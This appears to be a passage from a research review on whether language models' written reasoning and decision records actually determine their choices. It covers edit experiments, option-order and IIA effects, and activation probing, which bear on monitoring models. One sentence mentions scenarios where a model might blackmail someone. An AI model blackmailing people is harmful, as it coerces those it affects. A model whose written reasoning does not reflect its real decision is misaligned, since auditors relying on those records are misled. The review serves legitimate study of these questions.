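Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect an effect on the unmentioned option in Part A. If a model were looking for a director's date of death, adding one to the profile of a film it hadn't mentioned should also increase its preference for that film. The counts of 17 and 6 are in the expected direction, but the difference is not significant after correction. The same comparison is significant after correction in Part C, but this depends on Mistral-7B, without which the uncorrected p-value rises to 0.30.

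Neither effect of content replicated in Part B. With so few discordant pairs, the effects may be absent in those models, or the sample may have been too small to find them. All three models also descend from the Qwen family, so even a successful replication would have been a narrow test of generality. In a further check on two models from other families, the missing fact raised the probabilities at both options, but its effect on the actual choices at the rejected option was not statistically significant.

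The strongest result in the table comes from adding irrelevant text. In Part C, the model chose the option with the irrelevant sentence only when it was the rejected option in 36 cases, and only when it was the unmentioned one in 9. The difference is about 5 points across roughly 550 items, as large as the effect of the missing fact in Part A. If an experiment had edited only the rejected option and compared the result with an unedited re-ask, some of the effect of adding irrelevant text would have been attributed to the stated reason.

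One possible explanation is that a model tends to name its second choice when asked what it ruled out. Before any edit in Part C, the rejected option had an average probability of 0.140, against 0.060 for the unmentioned one, so a smaller increase would make it the model's choice. Rastogi looked at 87 items where the two probabilities were within a factor of three and still found 8 discordant pairs against 1. But 85 of those items came from Llama, so the explanation could still hold for the other models. The forced probabilities also moved in the opposite direction to the choices here, and none of the three reasons Rastogi tested explains the disagreement.

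Even the comparison at a fixed place has a weakness, because the relevant and irrelevant sentences differ in fluency. In the example, the control sentence claims that a silent film was a season of Chilean football. Among the third of items whose two sentences were closest in fluency, the odds ratio in Part A fell to 2.00, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.099. Another confound worked against the effect, since the relevant sentence more often named a third candidate. When Rastogi removed the pairs where either sentence did so, the ratio rose to 4.75. Rastogi concludes that these comparisons put bounds on an effect but do not establish one.

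### What a reason given afterward can show

In about 32% of the specific rejections, the profile already contained the information given as missing, such as a date of death. Rastogi couldn't test these reasons by filling a gap, so the 5-point effect comes only from cases where the information was actually missing. It also excludes the cases where the model had rejected the correct answer, which made up 18.8% of the items attempted.

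The first version of the program that read the models' answers sometimes mistook a rejected option for the chosen one. In the film example, the reply under R2 begins with *Nootrukku Nooru* and then explains why the model ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, but the program recorded *The Hole in the Wall* as the choice. It made this mistake in 17.1% of the responses that Rastogi could check. With the error in place, six of the twelve comparisons would have survived the correction instead of four.

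The model gave its reason after it had chosen, which limits what the result means for decision records. It usually gave a reason only because Rastogi asked. In a pilot, models named a rejected option and its fault in 72.5% of items when asked, but in 20.8% without being asked. Each re-ask was also a fresh prompt that contained neither the earlier choice nor the complaint, so the written reason could not have influenced either decision. Rastogi tested whether the reason predicts which change to the evidence would alter the choice. That would be useful to an auditor, but a model could pass this test even if writing reasons never affected what it chose.

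In the parcel record, the comments come before the choice, so the model can draw on them when it chooses. They might therefore matter more than the reasons in Rastogi's experiment. Testing that requires editing the model's own text.

### Editing a checklist that should fix the decision

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited such text in tasks where a fixed rule turns it into the decision. Some developers have a model fill in a checklist before it decides, in the hope that a person can correct the checklist and so correct the decision. The researchers tested whether this works with 12 models and four tasks:

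- In chemistry grading, the model marks each item on a supplied checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of items marked true.
- In fact-checking, it answers supplied yes-or-no questions about a claim, and the answers determine the verdict.
- In table-checking, it writes a formal query that tests a statement against a table, and the query comes out true or false.
- In code prediction, it writes out the value of each variable as a short program runs, then gives the program's output.

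Qwen3-8B graded a student's explanation of why it takes more energy to remove each further electron from silicon. It marked seven of eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, put the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply, and had the model write only the grade. It wrote 6, as the edited checklist required. For another student, the model had marked four items true but assigned a grade of 6. When given the correct checklist, with two items marked true, it changed the grade to 2.

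Across all the tasks, Somov and colleagues checked whether the model's decision followed from its own text before the edit, and whether it followed from the edited text afterward. The table gives simple averages of their results for the 12 models.

| Task | Decision fits the model's own text | Decision fits the edited text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
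| Table-checking | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Code prediction | 46% | 30% | 23% |

In fact-checking, an auditor who read only the finished records would see the verdict match the checklist 70% of the time. But in about a third of those cases, the verdict did not change to match when the checklist was edited. The original match must then have come at least partly from something other than the checklist, most likely the claim and the evidence, which had shaped both the checklist and the verdict.

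The models seem to rely on the list least when they can reach the answer another way. Without a checklist, their accuracy averaged 82% in fact-checking but only 27% in grading. In grading, the larger models mostly followed the edits. In code prediction, more capable models followed the edits less. Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, gave an output that matched its own account of the program in 74% of cases, but followed the edited account in only 17%. It could apparently work out the output from the code and ignore the false values.

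Models were also more likely to follow an edit that made a correct list wrong than one that made a wrong list correct, which makes it harder for a reviewer to fix decisions by fixing the list. Telling the model that the list was the ultimate truth had mixed results. With Qwen3-8B, the share of cases that passed both checks rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the model to prefer answers that followed edited lists raised the share to 73% in grading. In fact-checking, the share was 29% after training, even though accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.

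A more reliable remedy was to have the model pass its list to a program that computed the decision. The gap between the first check and the combined one then fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. Because the model's task was now mostly copying, we can learn little from this result about how a model weighs a list when it makes the decision itself. But it suggests that a shop could ensure the list determines the choice by having the model score each option and a program pick the highest total.

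This experiment has no irrelevant edit, but the exact targets partly serve the same purpose. An edit that merely disturbed the model would seldom produce the exact grade or output that the edited text implied. This check is weaker for tasks with two possible verdicts, where any change of verdict counts as following the edit.

These results apply only partly to decision records. The models wrote their own queries and variable values, but the prompt supplied the checklist items, and none of these texts is a list of options. The parcel record also has no rule that turns its comments into a choice. If the model still chooses a refund after reading that a new parcel will arrive tomorrow, it may have considered the faster delivery and found it insufficient. An experimenter can call the unchanged choice a failure to use the text only if the task has a fixed rule.

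### Harder questions give the text more influence

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested more directly the idea that models ignore text they don't need. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. Sometimes they changed a number, and sometimes they confidently asserted a wrong answer or ruled out the correct one, which is close to writing a false fault beside the refund option.

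The experiments used grade-school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects (MMLU) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The last three columns show how often the continuation ended in a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B's accuracy before edits | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
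| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

On the easy word problems, Gemma nearly always reached the right answer despite the error in its text. On the hardest set, the error led to a wrong answer in about four cases out of ten. Llama shows the same trend. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, the errors led DeepSeek's model, which learned from a system trained to reason at length, to a wrong answer much less often than the other two. Its rate of such answers also rises as its accuracy falls, but its order of difficulty is different. Before the edits, it answered 52.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, 38.5% on GSM8K and 20.2% on BIG-Bench Hard.

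The first comparison confounded task difficulty with type of edit, because only the word problems had edits to numbers. Jia and Mu therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Verbal edits to the word problems produced wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, which is still low. Numerical edits to a hard arithmetic task produced wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% for verbal edits to the same task. In a regression over 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and type of edit for 0.8%.

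That split understates how much the content of an edit can matter. On the hard arithmetic task, changing a number did 46 points more damage than a verbal edit, presumably because the rest of the calculation used that number. On logic and counting tasks, numerical edits did slightly less damage than verbal ones. So which edits are relevant depends on the task. An experimenter who edited a claim the model didn't use would wrongly conclude that none of the text affected the answer.

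The rates for the hardest set are also probably too high. Two people labelled 500 of the continuations without seeing the original labels. In a random part of that sample, they judged that the error had carried through in 24% of cases from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 44% under the original labels. Their rates were 15% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K, so the ranking is the same but the differences are smaller.

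These results are compatible with those from the anachronism task of Cox and colleagues, where misleading reasoning flipped more than half of the answers although the models seldom needed any reasoning. Cox and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning, while Jia and Mu changed one step and let the model write more, which gave it a chance to recover. Recovery was less likely when the error came early. Across all of Gemma's tasks, 33.5% of errors placed a quarter of the way through led to wrong answers, compared with 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through. Part of this difference arises because an early error leaves more later text to go wrong.

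For customer complaints, the analogous prediction is that a false comment would rarely change the model's choice in a routine case but would change it more often in a case that is hard for the model. A single flip rate for all complaints would then mostly reflect how many hard cases the experimenter included.

### Replacing text after the answer seems settled

Difficulty varies between questions, but the usefulness of text can also vary within one answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to find steps that came after the model had settled on an answer. They used the logit lens, which turns the activations at a given layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the text had yet stated the answer.

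The two agreed at 61.9% of steps across nine models and seven sets of questions. Of the mismatches they detected, 58.0% were what they call confabulated steps, where the text continued but the internal reading hardly moved. To test whether the model used this text, they replaced it with text of the same length from a similar step in the answer to another question. They made the same replacement at a nearby step and at a random step, then had the model give a short answer.

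Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random step lowered it by 2.1. The differences are statistically significant across 1,733 cases and support the claim that the selected steps mattered less than others. But they are small, and it may be more striking that replacing a random step with foreign text lowered accuracy so little. Most single steps had little effect on accuracy, whether or not Li and colleagues had classed them as confabulated.

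The near-zero average also combines effects in opposite directions. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a test of symbolic logic, but raised it by 9.7 points on a task about keeping track of shuffled objects. The contrast with nearby steps was clearest in models with 12 to 14 billion parameters.

They also cut the reasoning at these steps and had the model answer. On a logical deduction task, the model's accuracy was 8.0 points higher than when they cut two steps away. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, the difference was close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that in the harder calculations, the model was still working out the answer at steps where their reading did not change.

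Accuracy stays the same when an edit makes the model switch from one wrong answer to another, so it misses some cases where the text affected the choice. Customer complaints often have no single correct answer, so a test on decision records would need to count every change of choice. It would also need a different internal reading, since the one used here depends on knowing the correct answer in advance.

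### An edit can change what it measures

In all these tests, the model reads a text that it did not write. It may notice that something is wrong and stop relying on the edited part. The edit would then have little effect, even if the original text had been important. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in GPT-OSS-20B as it added three-digit numbers.

The model's reasoning for 111 + 435 contains the step "511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed 511 to 611 and checked whether the model wrote 641. Across five kinds of step, it followed the edit in 39.3% of cases on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from the previous line, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise wrote the original. By the usual interpretation of such edits, the written steps determined the result in fewer than half of the cases.

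When the model could continue freely, it usually corrected the error explicitly. It did so in 73.3% of a sample of 60 continuations that the researchers labelled by hand, and carried the error through to the end in 3.3%. In the rest, it returned to the right sum without mentioning the error, for instance by adding an extra step that cancelled it out.

To see whether the edit had changed the process, the researchers looked at attention, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded the model's attention on 20 other, unedited problems and imposed it on the edited ones. For one of the addition steps, this made the model follow the edit in 73.3% of cases, up from 21.1% when its attention could adjust. When the imposed attention came from edited problems instead, the model followed the edit in only 14.7% of cases, so fixing the attention doesn't by itself explain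 the rise.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the false number and relies less on it. Consistent with this, when they inserted the altered number directly into the network's layers, the model mostly followed it at layers 5 to 19 and mostly kept the original result at earlier or later layers. The model may check the text for errors in its early layers.

If this is right, a low flip rate can make a text seem to have no effect when the model normally relies on it. But the evidence is strongest for one step of one simple task, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly. Imposed attention is also artificial, and could force the model to use a written number that it would otherwise have checked against its own calculation.

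Text edits can also overstate the influence of the original text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, found that editing the text changed 88.2% of answers, while replacing the matching activations changed 76.9%. The flip rate from edited text therefore isn't a reliable lower or upper bound on the original's influence.

### Making the edit less strange

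Rastogi's irrelevant sentence, a remark about the colour of a box, controls for the disturbance of adding text. But it gives the model no error to detect, so it doesn't fully answer the objection from the addition experiment. A closer control would contradict the prompt on a point irrelevant to the decision. For example, the parcel complaint came with two photos, so the control could mention three. If this made the model rely less on the line about replacement, the experimenter would know that part of the response came from noticing an error.

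Edits that the prompt can't contradict are better still. A model can check 611 + 30 against the rest of the sum, but it can't check whether a replacement takes a day or a week unless the prompt gives delivery times. This problem may therefore affect comments about options less than it affects arithmetic, although a promise of delivery tomorrow could still seem implausible if the model's own estimate is a week.

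Another way to avoid foreign text is to use only what the model writes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance by sampling many continuations from just before the step and from just after it, then comparing how often they end in the original answer. In one solution to a competition geometry problem, two moments of self-checking seemed equally important when read, but one raised the chance of the original answer by 0.42 and the other had no such effect. Steps with large effects were relatively rare.

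For the parcel record, this method would show whether the line about replacement changed the odds of a refund, but not which claim in the line changed them. To test the claim about delivery time, the experimenter could sample many lists for the same complaint and look for one in which the model gave a shorter time. Putting that line into the original list would change the claim while keeping the model's own wording.

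Editing a list the model wrote itself raises another difficulty, because the model had the original claim in its context when it wrote the later lines. If an edit changes the replace line from a week to a day, the next line may still compare escalation with a week and call it slower. Somov and colleagues kept the rest of each checklist, which isolates the edited claim but can leave the record inconsistent. Jia and Mu let the model rewrite the later lines. This restores consistency, but the edit can then affect the choice by changing what the model writes about the other options.

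## Adding, removing and reordering options

Besides editing a claim about an option, an experimenter can remove, add or reorder options. If the choice then changes more often than it does when the model is asked again without any edit, the list had some influence on the choice. That influence may not come from comparing the options' merits. In several experiments, models changed their choice because of an option that had almost no chance of being chosen, or because of the order of options they had practically ruled out, which a comparison of merits would not explain.

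### What a comparison should ignore

Choice theorists call one relevant requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The ratio between the probabilities of two options should stay the same whatever else is on the list. For any two lists S and T that both contain options a and b,

P(a | x, S) ÷ P(b | x, S) = P(a | x, T) ÷ P(b | x, T).

In the parcel example, refund has a probability of 0.64 and replace has 0.21, a ratio of about three to one. Deleting "ask for details", which has 0.04, should raise these probabilities to 0.67 and 0.22 without changing their ratio. A menu satisfies IIA exactly, because it only rescales the preferences the model already had.

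The other requirement is order invariance, which means that reordering the list doesn't change the probability of choosing any option.

A model can meet both requirements without comparing anything if it has fixed preferences and ignores what the list says about each option. Violating IIA is also not always a mistake. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of a choice between "dog" and "cat", each with a probability of one half. If "feline" is added and cat-lovers pick at random between "cat" and "feline", IIA makes all three words equally likely, so "dog" falls to a third even though no dog-lover has changed their mind. It would be more sensible for "dog" to stay at one half. Adding a near-duplicate is therefore a poor test of whether a model chooses well, and adding an option with no bearing on the decision is a better one.

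### Adding an option that should not matter

Jev is a commercial decision model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) sent it 299,463 requests for *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, after fixing their hypotheses, materials and analysis. Most of the tasks were to identify the intent behind a short message, such as a bank customer's query. For each message, they took the correct label, A, and the wrong label that Jev rated most likely, B. They had Jev choose between A and B, then added a third option, C, and repeated the request with the three options in all six possible orders.

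They measured the log-odds L = ln(P(A) ÷ P(B)), with a small constant added to each probability because Jev rounds to two decimal places. Under IIA, adding C should not change L. But Jev can return different probabilities for identical requests, so some of any shift is noise. To remove it, they ran every list twice and computed

y = (ΔL)² − (n₂² + n₃²) ÷ 2,

where ΔL is the shift after adding C, and n₂ and n₃ are the differences between the two runs of the two-option and three-option lists. Noise inflates (ΔL)², and the subtracted term cancels that inflation on average. The square root of the average y gives the typical size of the shift that C caused, whatever its direction.

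| Option added to A and B | Probability it received | Typical shift in log-odds | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news topic from another task | 0.1% | 0.20 | 5.6% |
| A random label from the same task | 0.1% | 0.20 | 5.8% |
| A label similar to A | 1.0% | 0.31 | 5.3% |
| A label similar to B | 1.3% | 0.32 | 5.4% |
| A paraphrase of B | 10.4% | 0.52 | 14.7% |
| Nothing (identical request) | – | – | 1.0% |

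These results are for one of the two banking and general intent sets. The shifts come from the 319 messages where A and B each had a probability of at least 0.05, and the last column covers all 1,000 messages. The news topic had almost no chance of being chosen, yet adding it shifted the odds by more than the typical run-to-run noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76. Such shifts rarely changed the top choice, but where both labels were plausible, adding an option other than the paraphrase changed it in 14% to 16% of cases.

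The paraphrase caused the largest violation of IIA. Across both intent sets, it lowered the correct label's average probability only from 0.656 to 0.640, when IIA would have required a fall to about 0.49. This violation is also the most defensible, because Jev treated the paraphrase roughly as a sensible person would treat "feline". The same defense doesn't apply to the news topic, which is irrelevant to which of two banking labels fits a message.

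Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev takes the other options into account when scoring each one, though they didn't test the mechanism. When they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each option, adding options no longer noticeably changed the relative scores, but the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often. Presenting the options together apparently helped Jev choose correctly, but it also let an irrelevant topic affect the result. An experimenter who knows only that adding an option changed the choice can't tell which of these effects was responsible.

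Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model given all the options in its prompt, was less stable than Jev. Adding one option shifted its log-odds by 0.70 to 1.10. However, it chose correctly between two plausible labels only 55% of the time, so some of this instability may come from its poor ability to identify the right label.

These tasks have correct answers, whereas choosing between a refund and a replacement is often a matter of preference. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) found similar violations with opinion questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll. Johnson computed the probability that Google models from 2022, since retired or replaced, gave to each permitted answer. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". When "not at all important", an answer with little probability, is removed, the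 figures might become 75% and 15%. The ratio between the two answers falls from 12 to 5. Rescaling can't explain this, because it would raise every remaining answer, and the top answer loses 9 points. Johnson saw such violations repeatedly but offers these numbers as an illustration, so they don't establish how large the effect usually is.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports a milder effect in twelve models choosing between investments. Adding a third, plainly inferior investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two, but it rarely changed which one the model preferred unless the two were nearly tied. This suggests that deleting an unchosen option in the parcel record would mostly affect close decisions.

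### How the order matters

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick the one correct option from lists of 5 to 160, in tasks such as finding a relevant passage or choosing a diagnosis. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. On 1,000 passage questions, it dropped from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98.5% with 5 diagnoses to 49.0% with 640. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 8.5 points, so the length of the text doesn't fully explain the decline.

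As the lists grew, the models increasingly chose options near the start. With 160 diagnoses, 81% of Llama's choices came from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The preference remained when Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, which suggests that the models favoured early positions rather than small numbers.

In another test, Lin and colleagues first gave the model a list without the correct answer and noted which wrong option scored highest. They then inserted the correct answer at different positions. The later it appeared, the more often the model still chose the same wrong option. The model processed each list afresh, so it wasn't carrying over an earlier decision. A full comparison should reach the same choice wherever the correct answer appears, so the result looks more like a process that gives early options an advantage.

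With 160 passages, Llama's accuracy was 57.5% from a single request. Two remedies seemed to help. Having the model choose a winner from each of several small groups, then choose among the winners, raised accuracy to 71.0%. Collecting its choices from several shuffled lists and having it choose among those raised accuracy to 76.5%. The second gain is doubtful, though, because Lin and colleagues also report an average of 54.4% over five repeats of that method with the same model, task and list length.

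Order can also matter in short lists. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) shuffled each list once and counted how many answers changed. When Qwen3-8B identified bank customers' intents, shuffling changed 4.7% of its answers with 2 options, 8.7% with 4 and 17.0% with 20. Random variation can't explain all such changes, because GPT-6 Luna gave identical answers to identical requests, yet shuffling changed an average of 13.2% of its answers across five sets of questions.

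To find out which options' positions mattered, Huang and colleagues scored each option alone with a yes-or-no question, so that the order could have no effect. In lists of 20, the top three options usually held nearly all the probability on this measure. When shuffling changed an answer, the old answer, the new one or both were almost always among those three. One would expect the arrangement of the other 17 to make little difference. Huang and colleagues checked by shuffling the two groups separately:

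| Options shuffled | Answers changed, Qwen3-8B | Answers changed, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Top three only | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Other 17 only | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Moving the 17 unlikely options changed about as many answers as moving the three serious ones. The serious options kept their places and letters while the unlikely ones moved, so a preference for the first place or the letter A can't explain those changes. Weighing the merits of the serious options also seems unlikely to produce this result.

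Their remedy, Runoff, leaves unlikely options out of the final comparison. It scores each option alone and keeps the highest-scoring ones until it has at least three that together hold 99% of the probability. It ranks these finalists by score and has the model choose among them once for each rotation of the ranking, so each finalist appears in every position. It then averages each finalist's log-probabilities across the rotations. Runoff doesn't use the original order, so shuffling the options can't change the answer if the model responds identically to identical requests.

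Shuffling the options changed 18.6% of the two open models' answers without Runoff and none with it. Runoff raised average accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 0.8 for Gemma. Average accuracy was 69.0% with the full method and 63.3% with the separate scores alone, so here too the models benefited from seeing the finalists side by side. Runoff prevents the order of the options from affecting the choice, but the finalists still share a list, so one of them could alter the odds between the other two.

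### Changing a list that the model wrote itself

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the options. No published experiment appears to delete, insert or shuffle options in a list the model wrote itself. Somov and colleagues come closest, but the texts they edited were not lists of options. The tests below are therefore proposals.

Lists that models write themselves are usually short, which should limit the effects of length. But their order isn't arbitrary, since a model that leans towards a refund may well list it first. If a model lists a refund first and then chooses it, it may have had an early preference, or it may have picked the refund because it came first. Shuffling the finished list can separate these explanations, since a model with an early preference will still choose the refund, while a model that picks by position will choose whichever option is now first.

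For each test, the experimenter cuts off a finished record just before the choice field, changes the list of options, and lets the model write only the choice. The table shows what each of the four causal structures predicts if the original choice was a refund. "No change" means the choice changes no more than it does when the model is asked again with the original list.

| Structure | Delete refund | Delete an unchosen option | Insert a better option | Shuffle |
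|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding list | Best remaining option on the written merits | No change | The new option | No change |
| Inert list | Still refund | No change | No change | No change |
| Revisable preference | Another option, unless the preference is strong | No change | The new option, if it is clearly better | No change |
| Menu | Next option in the original order of preference | No change | The new option, if the model already preferred it to a refund | No change |

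In the simple forms of all four structures, shuffling the options or deleting an unchosen one should not change the choice. If either edit changes it, the list influences the choice in a way that none of the four describes, perhaps as the 17 unlikely options did in Huang and colleagues' test.

Deleting the chosen option is the most informative test. If the model still writes "refund" after that option is deleted, the choice can't have come from the edited list. This is strong evidence of a pre-committed choice, provided the experimenter has removed every trace of the refund. Other comments may still mention it, and a gap in the numbering would show that something is missing. If the model reasons before writing the record, its reasoning may also mention the refund. Somov and colleagues avoided this last problem by switching off reasoning mode in their Qwen3 models.

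One rival explanation is that the model repairs obvious omissions, just as the model in Kang and colleagues' addition test corrected false numbers. To estimate how common such repairs are, the experimenter can delete "replace" from records that ended in a refund and count how often the model then chooses to replace the parcel. If the model brings back deleted options only when it had originally chosen them, a general habit of repairing lists is an unlikely explanation.

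A switch to another option after the refund is deleted is much weaker evidence against pre-commitment. The model may have settled on a refund from the start and then picked a replacement because the format required it to choose from the list. If the choice field accepts only the numbers of listed options, the model cannot choose the deleted refund, however strongly it prefers it.

If an experimenter inserts an option that is attractive in itself, such as a refund that costs the shop nothing, the model may switch to it without using any of the written comments. The switch would then not show whether the list is a deciding list or a menu. The experimenter can instead insert "partial refund" into two copies of the list, with the comment "the customer has agreed to this" in one and "the customer has refused this" in the other. The model's choice should differ between the copies if the list is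 a deciding list and stay the same if it is a menu.

The comment should give a fact without recommending the option. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a sentence stating, without a reason, that the model's currently preferred move was correct raised that move's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

Ideally, the inserted option would also come from another list the model wrote for the same complaint. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared sources of replacement text in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences, and sentences from other models or contexts, had fairly small effects on how often it did so. Sentences the model produced when sampled again from the same point had much larger effects, and for some types of sentence they eliminated the behaviour. A handwritten option could likewise make a list seem less influential than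 it is.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter samples 400 parcel records, deletes one unchosen option from each, and finds that 18% of the choices change. The experimenter also puts each original list back unaltered and has the model write the choice again, and 11% change. These numbers are invented. The deletion leaves

18% − 11% = 7 percentage points

to explain. The re-ask has to keep the original list in place. If the model wrote a new list each time, differences between the lists would raise the baseline and could hide the effect of the deletion.

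If we treat the two rates as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 12 points. With only 100 records, the interval would include zero.

IIA predicts slightly fewer changes after a deletion than on a re-ask. In a record where refund has a probability of 0.64, a re-ask changes a choice of refund 36% of the time. Deleting "ask for details", which has a probability of 0.04, raises refund to 0.64 ÷ 0.96 = 0.67, so the choice should change only 33% of the time. The rate after deletion should therefore be no higher than 11% under a pure menu, and the 7 points slightly understate the departure from IIA.

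Subtracting flip rates can also hide an effect completely. Suppose the model chooses refund and replace equally often, and deleting "escalate", which it never chooses, changes the split to 90% and 10%. Two draws from the original split disagree half the time. One draw from the original split and one from the new split also disagree half the time, so the difference in flip rates is zero even though each option's share changed by 40 points. To avoid this, the experimenter can sample each list many times and compare each option's share, or compute the probabilities directly, as Rajput and colleagues did.

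Even a reliable difference of 7 points could have several causes, because deleting a line also shortens the list and moves the later options up. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a design that avoids both problems when testing models that judge the quality of texts. It keeps texts A and B in the same places, replaces a third text, C, with another, D, and checks whether the model's preference between A and B reverses. In the parcel record, the experimenter could replace "ask for details" with another unlikely option, such as store credit. If the choice still changes more often than on a re-ask, the length of the list and the positions of the other options can't be the reason.

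The deleted line may also have contained a useful fact. In the parcel record, the model rejects asking for details because "photos are attached", which is also a reason to trust the complaint and give a refund. A model that compared the options carefully could change its choice after the deletion because it no longer had that fact. To rule this out, the experimenter can put the sentence about the photos above the list in both the edited and unedited versions, and delete only the option.

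## Reading and steering the choice before the first option is written

When an experimenter edits a list, the model may detect the edit and stop relying on that part of the text. Researchers can instead leave the text unchanged and examine the activations just before the output begins. In the parcel record, these are the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the network has processed the whole complaint but has not written an option. If a probe can predict a refund from these activations, the prediction can't depend on the list. If changing the activations changes the choice, they may already contain something that influences it. Researchers have obtained both results, mostly for yes-or-no decisions, but neither result alone shows that the model had already chosen an answer.

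### Finding a direction and steering with it

Training a probe for the parcel decision takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many complaints and save the activations at the last prompt token, layer by layer.
2. Label each complaint by the choice the model eventually made, here "refund" or "other".
3. Use some of the complaints to find a direction that separates the two labels.
4. Score the remaining complaints along that direction and compute the AUC.

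The simplest direction is the difference between the class means. If x now stands for the activations at one layer, the direction is

w = μ_refund − μ_other,

where μ_refund is the average of x over the complaints that ended in a refund, and μ_other is the average over the rest. The score of a new complaint is the cosine similarity between its activations and w. Logistic regression is the common alternative. It learns the weights w that bring σ(w · x) as close as possible to the labels, where σ turns any number into a probability.

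Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with μ_refund = (3, 1) and μ_other = (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1), and a new complaint at (2, 1) scores 0.6, which points towards a refund. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x′ = x + αw.

With α = −1, the complaint moves to (0, 2) and its score falls to −0.45. If the model now offers a replacement, the direction may have caused the change, but so may the disturbance. The control is a random direction r of the same length and at right angles to w:

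r · w = 0 and |r| = |w|.

Here r could be (1, 2), which moves the complaint just as far but perpendicular to w. If r changes as many choices as w does, we learn nothing specific about refunds from the experiment.

### Yes-or-no questions in five small models

Cox and colleagues used the difference of means on two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a set of clues, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ends with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe uses the activations at the colon. For each task, they used 500 questions to find the direction and another 500 to test it. They shuffled which answer was A and which was B and labelled each run by the meaning of the answer, so the probe couldn't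 succeed by predicting a letter.

The accuracies below are simple averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.688–0.878 |

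The probes' AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 pairings of a model with a task. These scores are slightly inflated, because each comes from the layer that did best on the test questions. Cox and colleagues think the probes did worst on logical deduction because the models worked out those answers in their text. Reasoning raises accuracy most on logical deduction, but it helps almost as much with sports, where the probes did far better. Gemma 2 9B also fits this explanation poorly. Reasoning raised its accuracy on logical deduction by 24 points, the largest gain of all, yet it had the best probe on that task.

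On the anachronism task, Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right only 67% of the time after reasoning, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. If the errors were spread evenly between the two answers, a probe that detected only the correct answer would have had an AUC of about 0.67. The activations must therefore contain information that also predicts the model's mistakes.

### Why removing reasoning and replacing it give different results

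For each pairing, Cox and colleagues took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and intervened on the text in two ways. In one test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and had the model answer. In the other, they had GPT-5 make small changes to the model's own reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Averaged over the five models, the answers changed this often:

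| Task | Reasoning removed | Wrong reasoning substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Social acceptability | 1% | 18% |
| Anachronisms | 7% | 68% |
| Sports | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 6% | 32% |

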